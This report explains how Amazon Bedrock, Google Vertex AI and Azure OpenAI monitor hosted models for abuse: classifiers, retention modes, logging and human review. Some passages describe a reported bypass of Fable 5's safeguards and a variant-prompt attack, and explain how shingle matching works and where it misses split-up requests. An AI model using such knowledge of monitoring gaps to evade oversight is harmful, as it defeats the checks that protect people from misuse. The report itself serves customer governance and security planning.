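# Abuse Monitoring on Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI and Azure OpenAI: What Is Logged, Who Reviews It and What Model Developers See

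## How cloud platforms host other companies' models and watch for misuse

Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI and Azure OpenAI are cloud services that let a business use large AI models without running them itself. The business sends text, images or files to the service, a model produces an answer, and the cloud company bills for the use. Many of the models come from other companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and have terms that forbid certain uses. The cloud company or the model's maker uses automated and human checks, called abuse monitoring, to look for use that breaks those terms.

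Some of these checks only require access to the text while the platform processes it. Others require a stored copy that a program or person can review later. That copy may include a hospital's notes or a bank's correspondence, so customers with confidential data want to know who keeps it and who is allowed to open it.

Two of the three services have new names. Google now calls Vertex AI's model service the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (Google Cloud, *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, version of 29 November 2026). The component programmers use to reach Claude there is still called AnthropicVertex, according to Anthropic's guide *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* (version of 3 November 2026). Microsoft sells Azure OpenAI as part of Microsoft Foundry, a catalogue that also holds models from Cohere, Mistral AI, Meta and others (Microsoft, *Foundry Models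 frequently asked questions*, May 2026). Microsoft's data-handling rules use the term Azure Direct Model for a model that Microsoft itself hosts and sells in Foundry, which as of 1 May 2026 included every Azure OpenAI model.

### Four parties to one request

An insurer's website claims assistant, for example, involves four parties. The end user is the policyholder who types a question. The customer is the insurer, which holds the cloud account and runs software that adds instructions, and perhaps the text of the policy, to the question before sending it on. The cloud host, which is Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure, sells access to the model and receives the request. The model developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trained the model and has its own usage rules. In this report, "content" means both the prompts sent to the model and the outputs it returns.

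The host deals with its customer, here the insurer, rather than with the policyholder. According to the 4 November 2026 version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the customer is responsible for whatever its end users enter, and AWS sends questions about suspicious use to the email address on the account. If a policyholder tries to misuse the claims assistant, the insurer gets the email and may be the only party able to identify the policyholder.

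How much the developer can see depends first on who operates the model. AWS operates the models on Bedrock itself. According to AWS's *Data protection* (3 June 2026), AWS keeps one "Model Deployment Account" per developer in each region and copies the software into that account after the developer delivers its model. The developer cannot access the account, so it cannot see Bedrock's logs or customers' prompts and outputs. Under the other arrangement, the developer operates the model and the cloud company supplies the sign-in, the invoice and sometimes the hardware. Claude in Microsoft Foundry works this way. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* describes it as "operated by Anthropic" even when it runs on Azure's machines.

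On 17 November 2026, Google Cloud listed two versions of Claude. The "Google managed" version processes data inside Google's own boundary, while the "Anthropic managed" version opens Anthropic's own platform to customers who sign in and pay through Google. Two customers using the same model on the same cloud can therefore fall under different companies' data rules. Anthropic states that Google Cloud governs data handling for the Google-managed version. Even when the cloud company hosts the model, however, the developer can make access to the logs a condition of use. On 23 November 2026, Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* still contained such a condition for two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

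### From classifier to suspension

Monitoring begins while the request is still in progress. An earlier version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, dated 3 June 2026, describes a real-time classifier that assigns a type of harm and a level of confidence to each prompt and output. Azure's content filter looks for categories that include hate, sexual content and violence. Depending on the settings, it either blocks a call that matches or only labels it. A classifier doesn't need stored text because it works on text as it passes through the system, and Microsoft stated in April 2026 that it stores no prompts or completions for filtering. Flagged traffic is any request or output that a classifier has marked as possible misuse.

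A host can also keep the classifier's scores and discard the text. In June 2026, AWS described a system that used "classifier metrics" to find recurring behaviour without storing inputs or outputs. Such metrics can show that an account triggers the violence classifier hundreds of times a day, but not whether the account belongs to a crime novelist. They also omit anything the classifier missed.

The host then decides whether to store the content. It can keep nothing, only flagged traffic, or everything, and the choice can vary by model within one cloud. Bedrock used all three policies at once in the autumn of 2026. The 23 October version of AWS's *Data retention* gives Claude Opus 4.8 as an example of a model whose content AWS does not retain. By 4 November, AWS was keeping flagged traffic from most OpenAI models and all traffic from Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, in both cases for up to 30 days.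 A host that stores only flagged traffic can re-examine what the first classifier caught, but not the requests it missed. Storing everything lets the host look for those misses, but it also means holding a great deal of innocent content.

The second check is offline analysis, the automated examination of stored traffic after the response has gone back to the customer. At this stage, software has more time and can compare many requests. Someone who asks for a script that scans a network may be an administrator doing routine work, but the request looks more suspicious if it follows three others about a named company's staff and passwords. The software needs the content of those earlier requests to detect the pattern, so it can look back only as far as the storage period allows. Google allows storage for up to 30 days for what it calls Advanced AI, meaning certain powerful models from other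 developers. As of 23 November 2026, Google Cloud stated that both Google and those developers run investigative tools over the logs.

When Microsoft's algorithms detect signs of abuse on Azure, they may select a sample of the customer's prompts and completions, which AI models review before any person does. Microsoft stated on 1 May 2026 that it does not store content for this automated review. Its abuse-monitoring store is for the human reviewers.

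In human review, an employee of the host, the developer or the customer reads the content. This method requires the most stored data, because the reviewer needs the text itself and an identifier that links it to the request. Microsoft's reviewers, for example, retrieve items one at a time by request ID. Some customers cannot accept human review, and Microsoft lets eligible ones apply for an exemption. In July 2025 Microsoft added a warning to the exemption that detection "may be less accurate" without human review, but it did not say by how much.

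If the host concludes that something is wrong, it contacts the customer. AWS asks for information about the use and can suspend access to one model or to all of Bedrock, including when the customer doesn't reply. Google's employees may ask for clarification, and Google can cut off a customer's access to Google Cloud services generally for severe or repeated abuse. Microsoft can slow an account down or suspend it. A host needs only a record of the finding and an account to contact to send a warning, but a dispute about the warning is harder to settle without the text of the request. A host that kept only scores can report that it flagged a request but can't produce the request.

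### What zero data retention leaves in place

Under zero data retention (ZDR), the host stores no content once it has answered the request, subject to the exceptions each company states. Bedrock's equivalent setting is called "none". AWS says that under this setting it writes no request or response data to durable storage and shares none with the model's developer. Google Cloud defines ZDR similarly for OpenAI's flagship models, as processing requests without writing prompts, files or responses to persistent disk. Both definitions concern durable storage and don't rule out software inspecting the content.

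Real-time classifiers can therefore keep running under zero data retention (ZDR). Microsoft's nearest equivalent, modified abuse monitoring, exempts customers from storage and human review of their content. Microsoft states that AI models may still review prompts and completions in real time, and that if they detect severe or recurring abuse, it may ask the customer to accept human review again. Google still keeps billing data for ZDR projects, including how quickly the model responded and how many tokens (the word fragments that models process) it handled.

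A cache is a short-lived copy that saves the system from repeating work on a prompt it has just processed. For OpenAI's flagship models under ZDR, Google holds this copy only in volatile memory and deletes it within 24 hours. Google's own Gemini models also cache in memory by default, but when that memory fills up, supported models write data computed from the customer's inputs to encrypted disk storage for up to 24 hours. A customer whose policy forbids storage on disk has to turn off this durable cache, which it can do for each project.

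Optional features have their own storage rules. If a customer lets a Google-hosted model use Google Search through the standard grounding feature, Google keeps the resulting queries for up to three days. With Google Maps, it keeps prompts and outputs for 30 days. Customers can't turn off this storage, so a customer who wants zero data retention (ZDR) has to do without these features.

Programmers can also mistake "store=false" for ZDR, because it looks like an instruction to keep nothing. It is a setting in the Responses API, one of the formats for sending requests to these models. AWS warns that on Bedrock, some models may still retain the data for safety review even though the customer cannot retrieve it. On Google, the setting does not turn on ZDR for OpenAI's flagship models, and neither does a ZDR approval that the customer already has directly from OpenAI.

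AWS reserves the right to store and review images that it flags as apparent child sexual abuse material, and to report them to the authorities. Its two documents from autumn 2026 do not explain how this fits with a setting under which AWS writes nothing to durable storage.

### The customer's own log

The storage in the steps above is for the host's abuse log. The host decides what goes into that log and usually keeps it in its own storage. A customer-side log is a record of prompts and outputs that the customer switches on and keeps in its own cloud account. A company can therefore have ZDR with its host and still hold a year of its own prompts, or leave its own log off while the host stores everything. Google's separation of the two is somewhat less clear, since its instructions for achieving ZDR include leaving customer-side logging off.

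On 29 September 2026, Google Cloud nevertheless advised customers using Claude to enable 30 days of such logging so that they could track misuse by their own users. Anthropic also recommends at least 30 days. For the insurer with the claims assistant, this log is the most likely way to trace a warning to a particular conversation.

Bedrock's model invocation logging is off by default. Once a customer turns it on, it records the full request and response, the time, the model, the token counts and the identity of the account user or role that made the call, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* (version of 2 September 2026). The entries go to Amazon S3, which is file storage, or CloudWatch Logs, a searchable log service, in the customer's own account. The customer decides which of its staff can read them. AWS's sample access policy for S3 lets Bedrock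 write files to the customer's storage but does not give it permission to read them.

Bedrock accepts requests at more than one network address, or endpoint, but invocation logging works only for bedrock-runtime. As of September 2026, the log did not include calls made through the bedrock-mantle endpoint. A security team that has turned on logging may reasonably assume its record is complete when it is not.

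Google's equivalent, request-response logging, is also off by default. It writes to a table in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, which anyone with access to the table can read. The customer sets a sampling rate between 0 and 1 (0.1 records a tenth of requests). Sampling saves money but makes the log a poor tool for tracing one incident. As of 17 July 2026, Google Cloud listed columns for the full request, the full response, the time and the model, but none specifically for the caller's identity. Request-response pairs larger than 10 megabytes are not recorded. Google passes logs of certain models to Anthropic through a separate channel, which works whether or not the customer has turned on BigQuery logging.

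This logging may not work with newer Claude models. In July Google supported it only on regional endpoints, which send each request to one named region. In November Anthropic stated that regional endpoints serve only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models. If both rules apply, customers cannot use Google's log for any newer Claude model, even though both companies advise keeping a log. Google may have lifted its restriction between July and November, and its September advice made no exception for newer models, so a customer would do well to test whether logging works with a newer model before relying on it.

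Azure's diagnostic logging records the least. Microsoft's *Monitor Azure OpenAI* (June 2025) explains that the service generates logs automatically, but the customer has to route them to a destination before it can save or search them. The customer controls who can read them there. The default logs leave out prompts and outputs, despite a category named "Request and Response Logs", according to the June 2026 *Microsoft Foundry Integration* from Elastic, whose software collects these logs. To record that content, the customer has to put a separate Azure product, API Management, in front of the model as a gateway and log the traffic there.

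Azure's metrics give customers counts without any content. In April 2026 these included the number of calls that the content filter classified as harmful, the number it blocked, and a "Potentially Abusive User Count". An administrator can track these figures for a given deployment, but needs the gateway's log or the application's own records to see what users typed.

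## Amazon Bedrock: no storage by default, with retention for named models

In early June 2026, AWS promised that it did not store prompts or outputs for any model on Bedrock and that none of its staff read them. Its abuse-detection rules of 3 June described the checks as fully automated. AWS could run its classifiers on its own models and on other companies' models, including versions that customers had fine-tuned (trained further on their own examples).

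Without a stored copy, there was nothing for an employee to read later or for an intruder to steal. AWS explained on the same date that each model also ran in an account its developer could not enter. Customers therefore had to rely on AWS, whose Bedrock team owned and operated those accounts, rather than on OpenAI's or Anthropic's privacy policy. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*, this guarantee got Bedrock through companies' procurement and legal reviews.

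Under the June rules, AWS could compile metrics from its classifiers and share them with model developers. A developer might learn that the violence classifier had flagged 2% of a model's traffic, without receiving any of the text. AWS did not define the metrics or say whether they identified individual customers. By 4 November, it had removed the sentence about metrics from its rules. AWS now states that it does not share stored inputs and outputs with developers, which leaves open whether it still shares metrics.

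### June 2026: Fable 5 and the sharing requirement

On 9 June, AWS launched Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock under very different data retention terms. Anthropic had decided to keep content from its most capable models for 30 days on every platform to find misuse that a single exchange does not reveal, according to its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*. On Bedrock, the rule covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version that lacked some of Fable's safeguards and was offered by AWS to a small group of vetted customers.

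To use either model, a customer had to switch its account to a mode called provider_data_share, which let AWS pass content to Anthropic for storage and human review. On 16 June, AWS listed this as the only mode allowed for the two models. AWS warned near the end of its launch post that the data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary". Bedrock's web console had no button for switching modes, so someone had to send the command deliberately.

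Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, argued in Securosis' *aws destroyed the value proposition for bedrock* that Bedrock was no longer a neutral party between businesses and model developers, writing that "the broker is now a passthrough." He also objected to how AWS introduced the change. According to InfoQ, the command to share data went live in the same minute as the models, and security teams had no advance notice. AWS had documented a policy companies could use to block sharing, but only in an unannounced subsection.

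The change also created paperwork for regulated companies. Anthropic became a sub-processor, a company that handles personal data for the customer's supplier, so customers had to revisit their contracts and their records of how they process data. US law requires an agreement with a vendor before it can handle patient records, and one Reddit commenter with health data had one with AWS but not with Anthropic. A German commenter called the requirement a deal-breaker. These anonymous remarks don't show how many customers stayed away.

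Farris was also worried about the CLOUD Act, a law that lets US authorities demand data from American companies even if they store it abroad. AWS is an American company too, so European customers on Bedrock already faced that risk. With Fable 5, a second company would hold a copy of the data for 30 days, and the authorities could demand it.

His charge fits Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but not Bedrock's other models. AWS promised no change for models released before Fable 5, so a customer could stay on Claude Opus 4.8 and accept a less capable model. The June documentation made this promise unclear. In one place AWS gave Opus 4.8 as an example of a model whose data it retained, and in another it said it did not retain an Opus 4.8 response. By 23 October, AWS listed Opus 4.8 among the models for which it stores nothing under any setting.

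Both sets of rules could apply in a single conversation. When a safety classifier declined a Fable 5 request, the customer could have Opus 4.8 answer it instead, and AWS applied Opus 4.8's rules to that second call. Anthropic would presumably still have received the declined request, but not Opus 4.8's answer.

On 12 June, three days after access began, AWS cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users at Anthropic's request. Anthropic cited a US export-control directive. Classmethod, a Japanese consultancy that resells Anthropic's products, summarises Anthropic's account in *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). By that account, Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government responded with export controls. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. AWS's security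 chief, Amy Herzog, wrote in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that AWS testers had helped Anthropic improve the protections. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Bedrock the next day.

The dispute with the government was about the model's safeguards and did not change its data terms. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* still listed provider_data_share as a requirement on 26 July. But not all newer Claude models had this requirement. Claude Opus 5, which reached Bedrock that month, ran with zero data retention (ZDR) by default, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5 sharpens coding and cybersecurity work on AWS* (2026). Customers who bought the same model through Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic's own platform with AWS sign-in and billing, had to request ZDR.

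AWS replaced the sharing requirement when it launched Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Fable 5.1 is a Covered Model, Anthropic's label for models with a default 30-day retention rule on every platform, but on Bedrock it required only a new mode called aws_review. AWS said in its launch post that under this mode, prompts and outputs stay inside AWS and Amazon personnel do the human review. AWS did not explain in the post why it and Anthropic had changed the arrangement. By 4 November, Fable 5 had moved to aws_review too.

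Farris's main objection no longer applies to content, because AWS stated on 23 November that it does not share content with any model developer "today". But AWS has not restored the rest of its original promise for these models. It still stores their traffic, and its employees may read some of it.

An account can also keep its old permission to share data after the sharing has stopped. In Classmethod's *Claude Fable 5.1 Is Now Available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), a tester found that an account that had opted into sharing on 9 June was still in provider_data_share mode in September. AWS tells such customers they need not do anything, because it treats the old mode as sufficient for any model that requires aws_review. A cautious customer would switch anyway, because the old mode authorises sharing that AWS could in principle resume, and the change takes one command.

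### What AWS now stores, model by model

Most models on Bedrock still have no retention rule of their own. As of autumn 2026, the exceptions were most of OpenAI's models and the Claude Fable series.

AWS was offering OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 on Bedrock by mid-June. As of 4 November, AWS stored flagged traffic from both models for 30 days for offline analysis. It exempted OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b and the two GPT OSS Safeguard models. AWS gave no reason, but anyone can download these models, so a person planning to misuse one could run a private copy. The rule for OpenAI's models does not mention human review.

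AWS kept all traffic for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, and its staff might also read whatever a classifier had flagged. If a company sends 10,000 requests in a month and the classifier flags 12, AWS stores only those 12 with GPT-5.5, but with Fable 5.1 it stores all 10,000 and its reviewers may read the 12. Claude Fable 5.2 was in this group by 23 November, when AWS listed it among the models that require aws_review.

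AWS's abuse-detection rules of 4 November limit human review to flagged traffic. Its retention rules of 23 November, however, state that AWS may review data "on any request" to one of the named models. The retention wording may mean only that any request could be flagged, but a company deciding whether to send client files to Fable 5.1 should plan for the broader reading.

AWS divides its cloud into Regions, each a group of data centres in one area, and Bedrock can pass a request to another Region that has spare capacity. AWS stores any content it retains in the Region that processed the request. The 4 November version of AWS's *Claude Fable 5* shows that customers in European Regions could reach the model through Bedrock's main endpoint only by global routing, which may send a request anywhere in the world. A company in Frankfurt could therefore have its prompts stored on another continent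 for up to 30 days.

AWS has a separate rule for child sexual abuse material that applies to all models. In June, AWS checked images uploaded by customers, either with a classifier or by hash matching, which compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. It blocked apparent matches and could report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US organisation that collects such reports. AWS did not mention storing the images. By 4 November, the rule also covered images produced by a model, and AWS had added that it may store a flagged item and have it reviewed, solely to decide whether it is abuse material. AWS set no time limit on that storage.

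### How the retention setting works

Customers use a setting called the data retention mode to tell AWS which of these rules they will accept. AWS ranks the modes from strictest to most permissive, and each model has a minimum mode. A request goes through only if the customer's mode is at least as permissive as the model's minimum. This is how the modes stood on 23 November.

| Mode, strictest first | What the customer permits |
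|---|---|
| none | No durable storage by AWS and no sharing with the developer |
| default | Whatever storage the model's own rule requires, by AWS only |
| aws_review | The same, plus reading by AWS staff where the developer requires it |
| provider_data_share | Formerly sharing with the developer; AWS now handles it like aws_review |

An account's mode determines which models a customer can call, but what AWS stores depends on the model. AWS stores nothing from any model that can run under "none". Opus 4.8 can, so moving an account from "none" to "aws_review" does not make AWS start storing requests to it. Classmethod warned in September that all prompts and outputs from an account in "aws_review" become subject to retention and review, but this contradicts AWS's rules.

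Likewise, choosing "none" blocks Fable 5.1 rather than letting a customer use it without storage. AWS tells customers that they always control their retention policy, but refusing retention for this model means going without it.

Choosing "none" also disables background mode and makes Bedrock reject any request to save an answer. Under "default", the Responses API saves answers so that the customer's software can fetch them later, unless the programmer turns this off.

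Customers can set a mode for the whole account and for individual projects, which are subdivisions of an account. A fifth value, "inherit", means that no choice has been made at that level, and it is what every new account and project starts with. AWS finds the mode that applies to a request, the effective mode, in this way:

effective mode = the first value other than "inherit" in the order project, account, model default

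A project set to "inherit" in an account set to "none" therefore runs under "none". A project can also override its account with a more permissive setting. If the account is set to "none" and an engineer sets one project to "aws_review", requests from that project can reach Fable 5.1. An account-wide "none" is therefore only a default unless the company also controls who can change project settings.

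Projects exist only on the bedrock-mantle endpoint. Requests through bedrock-runtime, the endpoint that AWS recommended for new applications in November, always follow the account's mode. This weakens the advice that AWS gave after the June launch, according to InfoQ, to put Fable 5 in a dedicated project and leave production work under zero retention. When Classmethod tried to reach Fable 5 through bedrock-mantle on 1 July, the call failed in all five Regions it tested. By 4 November the model was available through that endpoint, but only in Northern Virginia. A company that wants this separation on bedrock-runtime can use a second AWS account, since each account has its own mode.

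The setting also applies to one Region at a time. If a company sets "none" in Northern Virginia but not in Ireland, Ireland stays at "inherit", and each model's default applies there. Classmethod may have run into this in July. Its tester had already configured data retention, and a call to Fable 5 from Northern Virginia succeeded, but one from Tokyo failed with a message that mode "default" was not available for the model. The tester did not establish the cause, but an unconfigured Region would produce the same message.

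### One account set to "none", three models

For example, the insurer with the claims assistant has its Northern Virginia account set to "none" and all its projects set to "inherit", and it has no special exemption. The effective mode for every request is therefore "none".

The insurer first calls Claude Opus 4.8. AWS lists "none" among the modes this model accepts, so the call succeeds and AWS stores nothing.

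The insurer next calls GPT-5.5. The call probably fails, but this is an inference, because AWS's retention rules of 23 November do not list the modes that OpenAI's models accept. AWS normally keeps flagged traffic from GPT-5.5, and it blocks accounts set to "none" from any model that requires retention. It also tells customers who want full ZDR on OpenAI's models to request it, which would be unnecessary if they could get it by changing the mode themselves. The insurer can check beforehand by querying the bedrock-mantle endpoint for the model's details, which include the accepted modes and whether the model is available to that account. Bedrock's other management interface does not offer this check.

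The call to Fable 5.1 fails because the model requires at least aws_review. On bedrock-mantle the model appears as "unavailable". On bedrock-runtime the request returns a ValidationException. Bedrock returns the same error for a blocked image of apparent child abuse, so the insurer's software needs to read the accompanying message to tell the two apart. In *How to Fix Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Error on Amazon Bedrock*, Elizabeth Fuentes of AWS describes the same failure for accounts left at "default". Bedrock rejects the request before the model processes any tokens, and no change to the customer's software will fix it.

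Here is what would happen if the insurer changed its mode.

| Account mode | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | Runs; nothing stored | Probably blocked | Blocked |
| default | Runs; nothing stored | Runs; flagged traffic kept up to 30 days | Blocked |
| aws_review | Runs; nothing stored | Runs; flagged traffic kept up to 30 days | Runs; all traffic kept up to 30 days, AWS staff may read what is flagged |

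If the insurer moves its account to "aws_review" because one team wants Fable 5.1, every other team can also call GPT-5.5, and AWS will store any GPT-5.5 traffic the classifier flags. The insurer would need a separate rule about which models its staff may use.

### Locking the setting

A large company may have hundreds of AWS accounts, and an engineer in any of them might change the mode to try a new model. The company can prevent this with a service control policy, an AWS rule that applies to all the accounts in an organisation. AWS supplies two templates. One rejects any attempt to set a mode other than "none". The other rejects only aws_review and provider_data_share, for companies that accept some storage but don't want AWS's staff to read their content.

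These policies apply only to attempts to change the mode, so they don't alter existing settings. When Fable 5 went offline in June, InfoQ advised teams that had opted into sharing to restore zero retention by adopting Farris's version of the policy. The policy would have stopped further opt-ins, but a team already in provider_data_share would also have had to reset its mode.

AWS overstates the effect of the stricter template when it says the template ensures "no inference data is ever retained". Under AWS's own rules, an account that nobody has configured is set to "inherit" rather than "none", so a call to GPT-5.5 uses the model's default and AWS may retain flagged traffic. To prevent retention, an administrator has to set "none" in every Region the company uses and then apply the policy.

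The policy also needs to cover both ways customers can change the mode, through bedrock-mantle and through Bedrock's older management interface. AWS provides a separate policy statement for each, and if a company copies only one, users can still change the mode through the other interface.

Security tools can also miss a change of retention mode after it is made. AWS records administrative actions in CloudTrail, which lists those on bedrock-mantle under a different source name from those on the rest of Bedrock. InfoQ pointed out in June that a tool monitoring only the name used for the rest of Bedrock would miss a change made through bedrock-mantle.

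### Who can get an exemption

AWS considers ZDR requests separately for each account and model, in coordination with the model's developer. For OpenAI's models, "eligible customers" apply through their AWS account team, but AWS's abuse-detection rules do not define who is eligible.

On 23 October, AWS stated that Anthropic managed eligibility for ZDR on Claude models, and it referred customers to their Anthropic representative. By 23 November, AWS was granting ZDR to customers who qualified for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), Anthropic's programme for keeping monitoring data in storage that the customer controls. Customers could ask AWS whether they qualified. The ZDR exemption is interim and ends on 31 December 2026.

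After approval, AWS adds "none" to the modes the model accepts for that account. If the insurer won an exemption for Fable 5.1, its call under "none" would succeed. AWS's general rule is that it keeps nothing from a model that accepts "none", so storage for that model would stop even if the account were in a more permissive mode.

### Enforcement

AWS enforces the model developer's usage rules as well as its own acceptable use and responsible AI policies. A customer who follows Amazon's rules can therefore still get a warning for breaking Anthropic's.

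Enforcement on Fable 5 often begins with a refusal. The model has classifiers that block certain requests in cybersecurity and biology, and AWS warned in November that refusals are "materially higher" than on earlier Claude models. A refusal is returned as a successful response with a label that gives the reason, so software that checks only for errors will miss it. Customers pay nothing if the classifier blocks the prompt before the model starts responding, but they pay for any text already produced if it stops an answer partway through.

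The June rules allowed AWS to respond to a wider problem by suspending access to Bedrock as a whole. By 4 November, AWS could also withdraw a single model, so a company can keep its claims assistant running while it argues about another team's use of Fable 5.1.

The evidence in such an argument depends on the model. AWS can review up to 30 days of everything the company sent to Fable 5.1. For GPT-5.5, it has only the requests that its classifier flagged, without the surrounding unflagged requests that might show an innocent purpose. For Opus 4.8, it has no stored text.

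## Google Vertex AI: logging that depends on the model and the customer's contract

What AWS stores on Bedrock depends mostly on the model, while what Google stores on Vertex AI also depends on the customer's contract. A business that signs up on the web accepts the Google Cloud Platform Terms of Service (the "online terms" here). Larger customers often sign a Cloud Master Agreement instead. If two companies send the same suspicious prompt to the same Gemini model, Google may keep one company's copy for three months and store nothing for the other.

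As of 23 November 2026, Google Cloud had three sets of abuse-monitoring rules for the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI. One covers ordinary Google models, another covers "Google Frontier Models", and the third covers "Advanced AI" from other developers.

| Model | Customer on the online terms | Customer with a Cloud Master Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Google models | Google may keep suspicious prompts for up to 90 days, and its staff may read them | No abuse logging by default |
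| Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) | Google may keep prompts and responses for up to 30 days in the customer's environment, and its staff may read flagged prompts | Same storage, but no human review by default |
| Advanced AI, such as Claude Fable and GPT Astra | Google keeps all prompts and responses for up to 30 days, and its staff may read flagged prompts | Same as under the online terms |

### Ordinary Google models

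For most Gemini models, Google may log a customer's prompts for abuse monitoring only if its classifiers detect suspicious activity that needs investigation. It uses the logged prompts to find out whether the customer has broken its policies, and may keep them for up to 90 days.

These rules mention prompts but not responses. For the insurer with the claims assistant, one logged prompt could contain the insurer's instructions, part of a policy and the policyholder's question. The Google employee reading it would not see the model's reply unless a later prompt in the same conversation included it, as often happens in chat software. The employee may therefore struggle to tell whether the model refused.

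Section 4.3 of the online terms, "Generative AI Safety and Abuse", gives Google the right to log these prompts. Google Cloud added the section on 17 October 2024. Customers with a Cloud Master Agreement are exempt by default, without having to apply. Because this exemption is only a default, an individual agreement could still allow logging.

The exemption covers only abuse logs, and some features store content for other reasons. According to Google Cloud, as of 29 November the Interactions API, which tracks a conversation for the programmer, saved prompts and responses unless the programmer set "store" to false. The Deep Research agent kept prompts and session data for seven days. Customers could delete a session sooner but could not turn the storage off. CodeMender, an agent that finds and fixes flaws in software, could hold parts of a customer's source code for up to seven days during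 a scan, but Google cleared the code within seconds after the scan ended. A customer with a Cloud Master Agreement that wants no storage still has to check each feature it uses.

### Google Frontier Models and "anonymized shingles"

Google added its rules for Frontier Models between late August and 23 November 2026. They cover one model so far, Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), whose name suggests it refuses fewer cybersecurity requests. Google Cloud did not list the standard Gemini 4 Argon, which therefore appears to fall under the ordinary rules.

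Google may log this model's prompts and responses for up to 30 days without first suspecting abuse. It stores the logs "inside the customer's environment" at no charge, but does not define that phrase or say whether the customer can open or delete the logs.

Google also runs software over this traffic to analyse usage patterns and create "anonymized shingles", a term Google does not define. In computing, a shingle is a short sequence of consecutive words or characters that overlaps with the next sequence. Programs compare shingles to find nearly identical texts.

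For example, "scan this network for open ports" contains four three-word shingles: "scan this network", "this network for", "network for open" and "for open ports". If someone changes "this" to "that", the last two remain the same. A common measure of similarity is:

similarity = number of shingles found in both texts / number of different shingles found in either text

The two short prompts share two shingles out of six, so their similarity is one third. In a longer text, changing one word lowers the similarity much less. A 200-word prompt has 198 three-word shingles, and changing a word in the middle alters three of them. If no shingle repeats within either version, the similarity between the two versions is 195/201, or about 97%.

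This could help Google find someone who keeps rewording a forbidden request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (23 October 2026 version) describes an attack in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. Most of those variations would share most of their shingles. Shingles would be less useful against someone who split a harmful project into requests with no wording in common.

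Google does not explain how it anonymises them either. One common technique is to replace each shingle with a hash, a number computed from its words. The same words always give the same number, so a program can count matches without keeping readable text. Google might also remove the account's identity. Hashing alone gives limited protection, because someone who knows the formula can hash a guessed phrase, such as a patient's name next to a diagnosis, and check for a match. Google has not published enough detail to show whether this would work on its shingles, and it does not say how long it keeps them or whether they leave the customer's environment.

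Google says the logging is "ZDR-aligned" for customers with a Cloud Master Agreement because the logs stay inside the customer's environment and section 34 of its service terms gives it no right to have people read them. Keeping the logs there is consistent with two general promises in those terms. In July 2026, Google Cloud promised that, without the customer's permission, it would not store prompts outside the customer's account for longer than it reasonably needed to produce the output. It also promised not to store the output outside the account. Neither promise prohibits storing a copy inside the account.

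Storing prompts and responses for 30 days is not ZDR in the usual sense, and it does not meet the definition Google itself uses for OpenAI's flagship models. The arrangement may be good enough for a bank that only wants to keep Google's employees from reading its prompts, but despite the label, it would not satisfy a bank policy that forbids any stored copy.

Customers on the online terms don't get the second protection, because Google's staff may read prompts that its classifiers flag. These customers could also overlook the logging, because Google's 29 November guide to achieving zero data retention covers abuse logs for ordinary Google models and Advanced AI but does not mention Frontier Models.

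### Advanced AI from other developers

Google logs every prompt and response for models it labels "Advanced AI", whether or not a classifier flags them, even if the customer has a Cloud Master Agreement. On 23 November, Google Cloud applied the label to all versions of Claude Mythos and Claude Fable and to OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna families, but not to the other OpenAI models it offers. The 30-day retention period for Mythos and Fable matches the one Anthropic requires on every platform.

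Claude Opus 4.7 and later, and Claude Sonnet 5 and later, also count as Advanced AI, but only when the customer sets "advanced_ai_enabled" to true for use within Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. The programme vets customers who do cybersecurity work. If the insurer's security team used Opus 4.8 in that programme to test the company's network, Google would log all of that traffic. The Advanced AI rules would not apply if the claims assistant used Opus 4.8 outside the programme.

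This condition had no practical effect in August. On 25 August, Google Cloud listed the same models and setting but said it did not support the programme. By November, it was referring customers to enrolment instructions.

Google is less clear about whether it logs ordinary use of Claude Opus 4.8 under its 90-day rules. The heading limits those rules to Google models, which suggests that Claude is outside them. But Google also describes the services in scope as "Google's Generative AI Services", which could include other companies' models that Google hosts. A customer on the online terms should ask Google before assuming that it keeps nothing.

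Customers cannot protect any of these abuse logs with customer-managed encryption keys, which would let them make the logs unreadable by disabling the key. Google can still encrypt the logs with its own keys. Anthropic stated in October that eligible organisations could add their own keys to the conversations they must let it retain, but Google makes no exception for Claude.

Google applies Access Transparency to the logs for ordinary models and Advanced AI. This service gives customers a record of when Google's staff access their content. An insurer using it might learn that a Google employee had opened a logged prompt, but could not have prevented this by disabling a key.

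### Consent for each project

Google's general terms forbid it to store Advanced AI traffic outside a customer's account without permission. Customers give this permission by accepting Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, last modified on 30 July 2026. They instruct Google to store their prompts and outputs outside their accounts for up to 30 days, and agree that Google may review this data with automated tools or, where necessary, authorised staff.

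The instruction applies "regardless of any previous elections or permissions" by the customer, and the addendum overrides conflicting terms elsewhere in the contract. A company that negotiated an exemption from logging in its Cloud Master Agreement can therefore lose it for these models when an employee accepts the addendum. The addendum recognises one exception, a separate written agreement with Google.

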